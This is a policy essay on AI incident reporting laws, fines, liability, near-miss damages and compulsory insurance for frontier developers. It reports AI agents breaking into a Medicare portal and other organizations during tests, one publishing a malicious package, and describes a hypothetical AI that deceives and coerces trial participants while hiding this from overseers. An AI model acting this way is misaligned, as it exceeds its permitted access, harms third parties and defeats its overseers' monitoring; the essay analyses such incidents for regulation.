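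Nuclear engineers can trace the path from a stuck valve to a melted core. AI researchers have no comparably tested account of how an agent that breaks into a website might go on to cause a catastrophe. The agent might next steal credentials, hide from its developer's monitoring or copy itself to another company's computers, but nobody has reliable probabilities for those steps. Reports can still help developers fix recurring weaknesses. The number of reports is harder to interpret, since a rise may only mean that developers are looking more carefully, and a regulator that punished companies for high numbers would soon receive fewer reports.

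### What AI developers must report

AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

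Only the deception category covers near misses. The other three apply only after someone has been harmed, so they leave out most of what an aviation regulator would want to know.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Before the act was signed, ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* described the New York proposal as requiring reports of potential serious harm even before an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the bill closer to California's law, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls the two laws similar.

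The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in 2025, sets specific deadlines for these reports. Developers don't have to sign the code, but following it is a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline for the first report |
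|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

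The deadlines in the EU code start when the developer learns that its model was involved. California also has the faster 24-hour rule for imminent danger described in the first section. All these deadlines depend on the developer's knowledge, much as Germany's takedown deadlines started with a complaint, so they don't shorten the time before the developer notices.

California keeps the reports confidential by exempting them from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year. Such a summary would be informative if it covered thousands of incidents, but if it covered only three or four, omitting the companies' names and combining the cases would remove most of what an outside engineer could learn.

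### The Medicare and Anthropic breaches

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test that ran without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

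Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. At least 29 of those days passed after OpenAI had discovered the breach, so part of the delay came from how it handled the discovery. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

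The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day, and staff saw it on the afternoon of 11 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the late notice but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and its handling of the response.

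On the published facts, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this breach. Nobody died or was injured, and the agent got around the Australian portal's defences, not OpenAI's monitoring. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days, by 27 August at the latest, which was two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to California. SB 53 allows officials there to pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. It does not list foreign governments or the victim as recipients, and it does not require the developer to tell either.

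Anthropic disclosed three similar breaches on 30 July 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, at least three months before the disclosure. Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* describes the three organizations as unidentified, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how much damage the models did. Again, the breaches involved no injury or death that would have triggered a duty to report under SB 53.

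Neither case was a catastrophe, but near-miss reporting exists to collect events like these. The two cases also suggest that such events happen often enough to count. OpenAI's review had a known denominator for a rate of intrusions per run, the billions of runs it searched, but the rate would depend on how many intrusions the review caught.

California may soon ask for more of this information. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to propose ways of adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the duty, CalMatters reported. The resulting recommendations, which he presented on 18 November, include expanded incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The Office of Emergency Services would also investigate after any emergency shutdown order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance,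 according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state legislature would have to approve these changes. Investigating only after a shutdown would miss incidents like the Medicare breach, which ended months before anyone in government heard of it.

### Judging a company by its own account

Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, doubts that developers' own reports can establish whether their models are safe. Belli (2026) argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that SB 53 and the EU AI Act both depend mainly on self-assessment. The company chooses the test, decides what counts as harmful behaviour, runs the evaluation and publishes its safety framework without needing anyone else to confirm it. Outsiders can study a social media algorithm by collecting the public posts it recommends, but they have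 much less to check with a chatbot because only the user and the company can see the conversation.

He prefers the approach of EU food law, which defines "safe" and has national authorities sample products to check whether they meet the definition. Food inspectors can measure the bacteria in a sample and compare the result with a legal limit, but there is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe.

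SB 53's reports can be useful even if they do not prove that a model is safe. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks and sets no standard for the answers. Outsiders can then judge the precautions. If a developer wrote in its framework that test agents could reach the open internet and that nobody reviewed alerts at weekends, a security expert could object without 30,000 years of data or even one accident. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company takes a legal risk if it describes precautions that it does not have.

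This defence is strongest for precautions that a reader can assess from a description, such as isolating test systems or having staff on call. It is much weaker when a company reports that its tests found no dangerous capability, because that result depends on how hard the testers tried, which Belli says the company controls. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their results and say how much outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require outside evaluation. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030.

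Researchers found the discrepancies at X by comparing two sets of the company's own figures. Under SB 53, they could read a developer's safety framework but not its incident reports. If a company promised to detect escaped agents within hours and then reported one that it had missed for two months, only officials with access to the report could compare it with the promise.

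## Fines after the fact and the limit of what a company can pay

Economists who study deterrence assume that a company compares a possible penalty, such as SB 53's $1 million per violation, with the cost of obeying the law. Under this assumption, the company spends money on preventing harm as long as each extra dollar reduces the penalties it expects to pay by at least a dollar.

### Setting the size of a fine

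Call the harm H, the penalty F, and the chance that a court or regulator imposes it q. The company then expects to pay qF. It will weigh the harm as heavily as a loss of its own if qF equals H, which means that

F = H/q.

Suppose a platform's design does $1 billion of diffuse harm a year and the authorities have a 50% chance of penalizing the company. If the fine is $1 billion, the company expects to pay $500 million, so it will turn down a $700 million redesign that would prevent all of the harm. Doubling the fine to $2 billion raises the expected payment to $1 billion, and the redesign then saves the company money.

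Delay also weakens a fine. If the company earns 8 percent a year on its money, a dollar it must pay in ten years costs only 46 cents today, so the fine would have to be about $4.3 billion. A large platform could still pay that. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, according to Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), or about $4.3 billion every eight days.

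Fines for diffuse harm are hard to set because nobody has a reliable dollar figure for teenage depression or lost privacy, and a company can only guess how likely it is to lose a case. Lawmakers therefore tend to set maximum fines as a share of turnover or as an amount per violation, neither of which necessarily matches the harm.

### What platforms have paid

The European Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, almost 22 months after the law began to apply in full. It fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, because X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, and researchers could not reliably use its archive of advertisements (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In May 2026, the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment (Loyens & Loeff, *The Commission takes the lead*).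 In July, it fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, the largest DSA fine so far (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*).

By early December 2026 the Commission had preliminarily found breaches in 20 cases but had fined only these three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. This does not mean q is 15 percent, because some of the cases are still open and others may end in an agreement. In response to criticism of its pace, the Commission says that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines.

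American penalties have been much larger. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested data from as many as 87 million users through an outside app. New Mexico sued over the same scandal in 2021, and on 21 October 2026 a state judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. According to the Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*, jurors found 26 of the company's statements misleading and counted more than 43 million violations, based on the size of each statement's audience. State law allows up to $5,000 per violation. The judge found that the law warranted more than $219 billion, then reduced it to less than $600 per violation. Meta says it will appeal.

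Other American cases in 2026 concerned young users. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). That month, a Santa Fe jury ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million for misleading users about children's safety, and a judge later added $567 million for a teen mental health fund. In August, a week into a federal trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. That is at most $1.7 billion a year on average, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta had told the court that penalties in the case could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts quoted by Newsday considered unlikely, if not impossible.

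New Mexico's lawyers had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if its share price fell. Meta's shares traded 2 percent higher after the $25 billion order, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Ordered To Pay New Mexico $25 Billion For Deceiving Users* (2026). The rise is only weak evidence that the penalty failed, because investors had known about the verdict for almost four weeks, may have feared a larger penalty, and could expect an appeal to reduce this one. Still, $25 billion was only about 1.4 percent of Meta's market value of $1.8 trillion.

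### Conduct after a penalty

The August settlement requires Meta to redesign parts of its products. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

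Some of the terms depend on what Meta's competitors do. The daily limit falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms, and PBS reports that the states receive about 30 percent of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt comparable safeguards. These conditions address a company's worry about acting alone, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead.

The judge approved the deal on the day the parties announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). It is too early to know whether teenagers will be better off. Child safety experts and some former Meta employees dismissed the company's earlier safety features as cosmetic, and the auditor's reports should make it easier to judge the new ones. The safeguards a judge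 ordered in New Mexico's own child safety case are less certain. PBS reports that they cover only children in that state, that Meta has no deadline for introducing them, and that it plans to appeal.

In Europe, Meta agreed to change its reporting system before it had paid anything. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's services could be in breach of the DSA. About 14 months later, the company promised to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and it has another four months to make the change. The maximum fine would have exceeded €12 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. Deterrence theory predicts this kind of result, since a company responds to the penalty it expects.

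Temu's response to its fine is harder to interpret. In October 2026 the Commission accepted the company's plan for a risk analysis tailored to its marketplace, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). But in November the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's safety measures were also inadequate. Temu often did not check the test reports it required from sellers, and a trader whose shop it closed could keep selling through other shops, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). Some of that conduct may date from before the fine, so the finding does not prove that the fine had no effect.

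### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that bear on whether society should control a risk through liability or through safety regulation:

- whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk and about ways to reduce it;
- whether the company could pay in full for the harm;
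- whether it might escape a lawsuit altogether;
- how much each system costs to run.

Liability works well for the false post about the restaurant owner, because the owner can find the author and the author can afford the damages claimed. Having an official approve every post in advance would be far too expensive, whereas courts only have to deal with the few posts that lead to a dispute.

In the attack on the station, the developer probably knows its model better than any official does, which favours liability. But it might be unable to pay, and it might never be sued if nobody can trace the attackers' knowledge to its model, which favour regulation. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that society generally does best to use both, because regulators lack perfect information and some companies escape suit or cannot pay.

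In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explained how inability to pay affects a company's decisions. A person with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because they lose everything either way. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may also spend too little on running it safely.

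A hypothetical AI catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year has an expected loss of $1 billion a year, the same as for the platform with the harmful design. But a developer worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million a year. If the only penalty is a fine capped at 3 percent of turnover, and turnover is $50 billion, the developer would pay at most $1.5 billion, and its expected loss falls to $1.5 million a year. These figures assume that a penalty is certain to follow the catastrophe. If the chance of a penalty were 50 percent, the formula would double the fine to $2 trillion, which would make no difference to a company that could not pay $1 trillion.

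How much this matters depends on what the company would have done with a stronger incentive. In Shavell's model, a company that spends x on care has a probability p(x) of causing an accident with loss L. The socially best level of spending minimizes x + p(x)L, but a risk-neutral company that can lose only y minimizes x + p(x)y.

Suppose the yearly probability starts at 0.1 percent and halves with every extra $35 million a year the developer spends on precautions. (More exactly, p(x) = 0.001e^(−x/k), where x is yearly spending on precautions and k is $50 million.) Further spending stops paying for itself at x = k ln(0.001y/k), or at zero if that expression is negative.

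| What the developer can lose | Its yearly spending on precautions | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, the whole harm | $150 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| $100 billion | $35 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| $1.5 billion | nothing | 1 in 1,000 |

A developer with $100 billion at stake accepts ten times the risk society would want. With only $1.5 billion at stake, even the first dollar it spends on precautions saves it three cents in expected fines. Real developers have other reasons to be careful, including their reputation and the danger to their own staff, who would also live through the catastrophe, so these numbers cover only what the threat of payment adds.

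The table is based on strict liability, under which the company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell showed that this gives a stronger incentive to take care, because a company that meets the standard avoids all liability. Suppose the standard in the example requires the full $150 million of precautions. A developer with $100 billion would still fall short of it, because $35 million of precautions plus $50 million of expected losses is cheaper. But one with more than about $370 billion would comply, even though it could not pay for the whole catastrophe. The rule works only if courts can say what proper care is, and they have no settled standard for frontier models.

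Some AI companies are now worth far more than the developer in the example. Roytburg (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at nearly $1 trillion in June 2026, and an October essay on the progressive news site Common Dreams gave a figure near $2 trillion for its planned share offering. Even at these valuations, a company might be unable to pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe. A valuation reflects the profits that investors expect, and much of it would vanish if the company's model had just caused a disaster, so victims could collect only from what was left.

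Small developers have the fewest assets to lose. Shavell (2005) considered minimum asset requirements, which would bar people from a dangerous activity unless they owned enough to pay for the harm it might cause. With a minimum of $1 trillion, only a handful of companies could develop frontier models. Compulsory insurance, or punitive damages after smaller accidents, might narrow the gap in deterrence while excluding fewer developers.

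### Penalty ceilings in AI law

The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at half the share of turnover that the DSA allows. The American caps are fixed amounts, regardless of company size.

| Law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| DSA, for platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover in the previous year |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher |
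| SB 53, California | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the European ceiling is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. But the total penalty under a per-violation maximum also depends on how many violations a court counts. New Mexico's maximum of $5,000 is 200 times smaller than California's, yet it produced a figure of $219 billion because the jury counted every member of the audience. A developer that fails to report one incident has probably committed only one or a few violations of SB 53.

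These fines have little track record. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. The RAISE Act is not yet in force. If enforcement takes as long as it did under the DSA, the first European fine for a general-purpose model would come in mid-2028.

These caps on fines don't limit what victims can claim in a civil suit. If victims of a catastrophe proved their case, the developer could therefore lose far more than the statutory fine, up to the value of its assets.

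### Whether existing law is enough

The Common Dreams essay argues that after-the-fact tools cannot work for the largest harms. After an explosion at a chemical plant, the law can compensate victims through insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds. These tools all assume that somebody can pay for the harm, as does limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Nobody can pay for a catastrophe that threatens humanity, so the essay concludes that only regulation in advance can work, through licences, independent testing and the power to halt an activity. It says Congress should create such a system before it lets frontier developers sell shares to the public.

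This argument is sound for human extinction, but it is weaker for the much wider range of events that count as catastrophic under SB 53. If a cyberattack destroys $5 billion of equipment, the damage is well within what a large developer can pay, and the prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to prevent the attack. The essay's own proposals allow for this. They would make insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms" a condition of a licence, and would make executives personally liable if they certify a model as safe without due care.

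Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, argued in an October 2026 op-ed that many laws already apply to AI companies. Product liability covers defective or dangerous goods, tort law forbids negligence and recklessness, and consumer protection law can apply when a business injures people by failing to take adequate precautions. Executives can be personally liable, and criminal law covers the worst conduct. She wants state and federal enforcers to use these laws now over the Hugging Face hack and similar breaches. She also distrusts voluntary commitments, because she thinks Meta's experiments with self-governance from about 2018 were meant mainly to keep the government away.

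Khan notes that several judges have allowed lawsuits of this kind against AI companies to proceed past the initial stage. Those decisions show that the claims are legally possible, though plaintiffs still have to prove them. Active enforcement raises q, the chance in the deterrence formula that a company pays. This helps with fraud, defective products and intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, where a developer could afford the damages, but it does not increase the assets of a company facing a trillion-dollar claim. Prison partly avoids this limit because an executive can be jailed even if the company has little money left. However, prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty state of mind, and prison sentences do not grow in proportion to the number of deaths.

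Khan does not claim that existing law is sufficient, and she also asks Congress to consider mandatory testing of advanced systems and truly independent supervision, which is close to what the Common Dreams essay demands. They differ more on what to do in the meantime. The essay's author would delay share offerings until Congress acts. Khan points out that even popular bipartisan bills often fail to get a vote, which is a good reason for enforcers to start with the laws they have.

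### Fines that do not wait for harm

A regulator can also fine a company for neglecting a safety duty, even if no one has been hurt yet. The Commission based its decision against Temu largely on flaws in a 2024 risk assessment. California can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own safety framework, whether or not an accident follows.

Such a fine has to outweigh only the cost of the precautions, which is usually far smaller than the cost of the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. Suppose the law requires the developer in the earlier example to spend $150 million a year on precautions, and a developer that spends nothing has a one in two chance of getting caught each year. Any fine above $300 million then makes it cheaper to comply. The AI Act's ceiling for this company is $1.5 billion, five times that amount. When the fine depended on a catastrophe, the same ceiling produced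 an expected loss of only $1.5 million, because the developer had a one in 1,000 chance of paying it. California would have to prove more than 300 separate violations a year for its fines to exceed $300 million.

These fines depend on regulators knowing which precautions to require, and the developer usually knows more about its model than they do. SB 53 deals with this by letting developers write their own frameworks, but a developer can then make violations less likely by promising very little. Fines are also slow. Regulators fined Temu about two years after the risk assessment at issue, and a frontier developer can release several new models in that time.

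## Damages for near misses, compulsory insurance and state backstops

A developer worth $100 billion cannot pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe, but it could pay for the risk of one while it is still solvent. A court might order it to pay after a smaller accident, an insurer might charge it a premium every year, or the state might charge it a fee before it trains a model.

### Punitive damages for what might have happened

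The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes strict liability for AI developers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. In near-miss cases, courts would award punitive damages on top of compensation to reflect the catastrophe that the same failure might have caused.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. It therefore awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the compensation.

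The $2 billion covers the whole risk only if the failure was certain to end in court. If the developer expected one such deployment in ten to lead to a lawsuit, it would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The damages therefore have to rise as near misses become rarer:

punitive damages per near miss = pL/m,

where p is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, L is its cost, and m is the yearly chance of a near miss that leads to an award. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.01 percent chance of happening each year, a tenth of the probability in the previous section's example. The expected loss is then $100 million a year.

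| Yearly chance of a near miss | Damages needed for each near miss | Effect on a developer worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | Loses a tenth of its value |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | Loses everything |
| 0.05% | $200 billion | Cannot pay |

The developer can pay only if m/p is at least L divided by its assets. Here the catastrophe would cause losses ten times the developer's assets, so near misses must be at least ten times as frequent as catastrophes. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, they would have to be at least a hundred times as frequent.

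Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if such "warning shots" are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect them to be. The intrusions at Hugging Face and Medicare support his view for escaped AI agents. Weapons are a harder case, because if an earlier group had asked a model for help with a chemical agent and then failed to make it, nobody would have been hurt and nobody could sue. The attack on the station might then be the first case to reach a court.

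In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) acknowledges other gaps. Developers could move to countries with weaker liability rules, and a court may be unable to collect from a foreign company with few local assets. Government officials respond more to political than to financial pressure, so the threat of damages would do little if a state took over the leading AI companies.

### Objections to near-miss damages

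Punitive damages for a catastrophe that never happened would be unprecedented, and Trout (2024) warns in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that they may violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution. Weil accepts that American courts normally require malice or recklessness and dislike awards many times larger than the compensation, but he thinks state courts or legislatures could change the doctrine. A statute could drop the malice requirement, but it could not override a constitutional limit on the size of an award.

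Trout also expects courts' estimates of catastrophic risk to be improvised and to vary widely. If the jury in the clinical trial case had put the risk at 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the punitive damages would have been $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury has at least seen the system fail. That is a fair answer to a regulator who claims to estimate the risk better, but some rules can work with a much rougher estimate. A regulator can require developers to isolate test agents from the open internet without knowing whether the risk is 0.02 or 0.2 percent, because the precaution may be worth its cost at either level.

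Unpredictable awards also give developers poor guidance. Trout suspects that companies might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety work.

Large penalties for near misses could also lead developers to prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. Weil recognizes that the cheapest way to prevent small harms may not reduce catastrophic risk by as much. Suppose a developer trains its model to avoid the kinds of failure that people notice. This cuts the yearly chance of a near miss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent but doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe. At $10 billion per near miss, the developer's expected payments fall from $100 million to $50 million a year, although the public is no safer from catastrophe. Courts could restore the incentive by doubling the award, but they would first have to notice that the risk of catastrophe hadn't fallen along with the near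 misses.

A developer might also hide its near misses. Pilots report their mistakes partly because the FAA usually waives the penalty, but a company that faces a $10 billion award for reporting a near miss has a strong reason not to report it. Courts could limit punitive damages to failures whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely. They would then need to understand how the failure and the catastrophe are connected, which is harder than estimating the risk of each separately.

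### How a premium brings the loss forward

An insurer can charge for the risk before any near miss occurs. It would have to charge the developer at least $100 million a year to break even on a policy covering the whole $1 trillion. If the developer could show that new precautions halved the risk, the premium could fall by $50 million a year, so the developer would save money if the precautions cost less than that.

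The developer would not buy such a policy voluntarily, because without insurance it can lose at most its $100 billion. That is an expected loss of $10 million a year, a tenth of the premium. Weil therefore supports a legal requirement to carry insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy its model. Weil admits that this requirement is partly a before-the-fact rule.

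The size of the policy matters as much as the requirement to have one. If the policy covers at most $50 million, a 0.01 percent annual risk of catastrophe adds only $5,000 a year to the premium. A law that required insurance but accepted a small policy would give the developer almost no reason to prevent the catastrophe.

To set a premium, an insurer has to know how likely a loss is, how large it could be, and whether the customer's precautions reduce the risk. Insurers learn this about house fires from decades of claims. They have much less data on AI, where known losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, over false information from an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Both figures come from *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a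 Washington think tank.

Allen also describes an October 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, which tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability. AI failed three outright. One was the maximum possible loss, because a single defect in a popular model could hit thousands of policyholders at once, whereas fires in different cities are mostly independent. Another was information, because the insurer knows far less than the customer about how the customer uses AI.

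Insurers sometimes price disasters without a long record of claims, for example by modelling how a hurricane damages buildings. The US government already requires them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks every year, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. The article, published by AI Frontiers, describes the exercise as a mixture of war-gaming and underwriting. It would make insurers state their assumptions about the losses, which outside experts could then dispute, though it would not show that anyone's probabilities were right.

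### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company has less reason to be careful when somebody else pays, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer, though he states that it did not fund the research.

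For frontier AI, Trout recommends a requirement that meets these conditions:

- it covers catastrophic losses and leaves routine ones to the ordinary market;
- it encourages the few major developers to use one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own;
- it bars pure captives, insurers that belong to the company they insure;
- it rests on clear and strict liability.

An insurer that writes a large policy has to inspect its customers in advance, because it can't afford to wait for a few disasters and then adjust its prices. A specialist insurer without competitors also keeps more of the benefit of any safety research it funds. The condition about liability addresses a known failure, which is that insurers may find it cheaper to help customers avoid lawsuits than accidents when the law leaves room for argument. Trout cites research which found that cyber insurers hired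 lawyers who buried damaging information.

The evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites studies of environmental damage in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes. In the United States, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer, although they had volunteered and were already safer than average. Other research found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. Car accidents are common, so success in reducing them is weak evidence of how insurance would affect disasters that have never happened. Trout concludes that insurers can generally price risks they know to be uncertain but struggle with risks nobody has thought of.

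*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual that would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool their safety research. Each developer would lose money when a rival was careless, so each would have a reason to insist on strict rules for everyone. But the members would write the rules that bind them, and might all prefer rules that let them release models quickly.

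### What insurers were selling in 2026

In 2026, most insurers were preparing to exclude AI risks, while a few specialists sold modest amounts of cover. Allen reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, and that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. A review of filings in 49 states found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies by midyear, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

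Many of these filings use standard wording from Verisk, which writes policy forms for the industry. One Verisk clause removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and some other injuries arising from generative AI, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2026). The clauses are optional, and insurers including AIG and Chubb have obtained the right to use them, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. The number of filings therefore overstates how many customers have lost cover. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to go elsewhere.

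The available policies are much smaller than the losses that worry the developers. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Allen writes that OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which is 0.03 percent of a $1 trillion loss. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic's filing for its share offering warned investors that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

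This shortage may become more pressing. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland foresees conflicts over who will pay. David Sacks, a member of the White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could in some cases refuse to cover executives' personal liability because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That might make executives take such reports seriously, but it might also make them discourage staff from writing them.

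### The nuclear precedent

The American nuclear industry faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, when private investors hesitated to build power plants that could expose them to ruinous claims. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what plant owners can owe the public and requires them to arrange the money in advance. The amounts below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and were current in July 2025.

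| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge on the pool | The same owners | 5 percent more, about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything beyond | Congress decides whether to provide more relief | No fixed amount |

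Together the first three layers provide just over $16 billion. The private layer costs the owner of a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year. Owners pay into the pool only after an accident whose damage exceeds the private insurance, and the scheme then divides the excess equally among the reactors (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, requires every owner that must carry the maximum private insurance to pay this deferred premium.

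The Act worked well as a way to compensate people after Three Mile Island. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the private insurance then available, so the industry pool was not needed.
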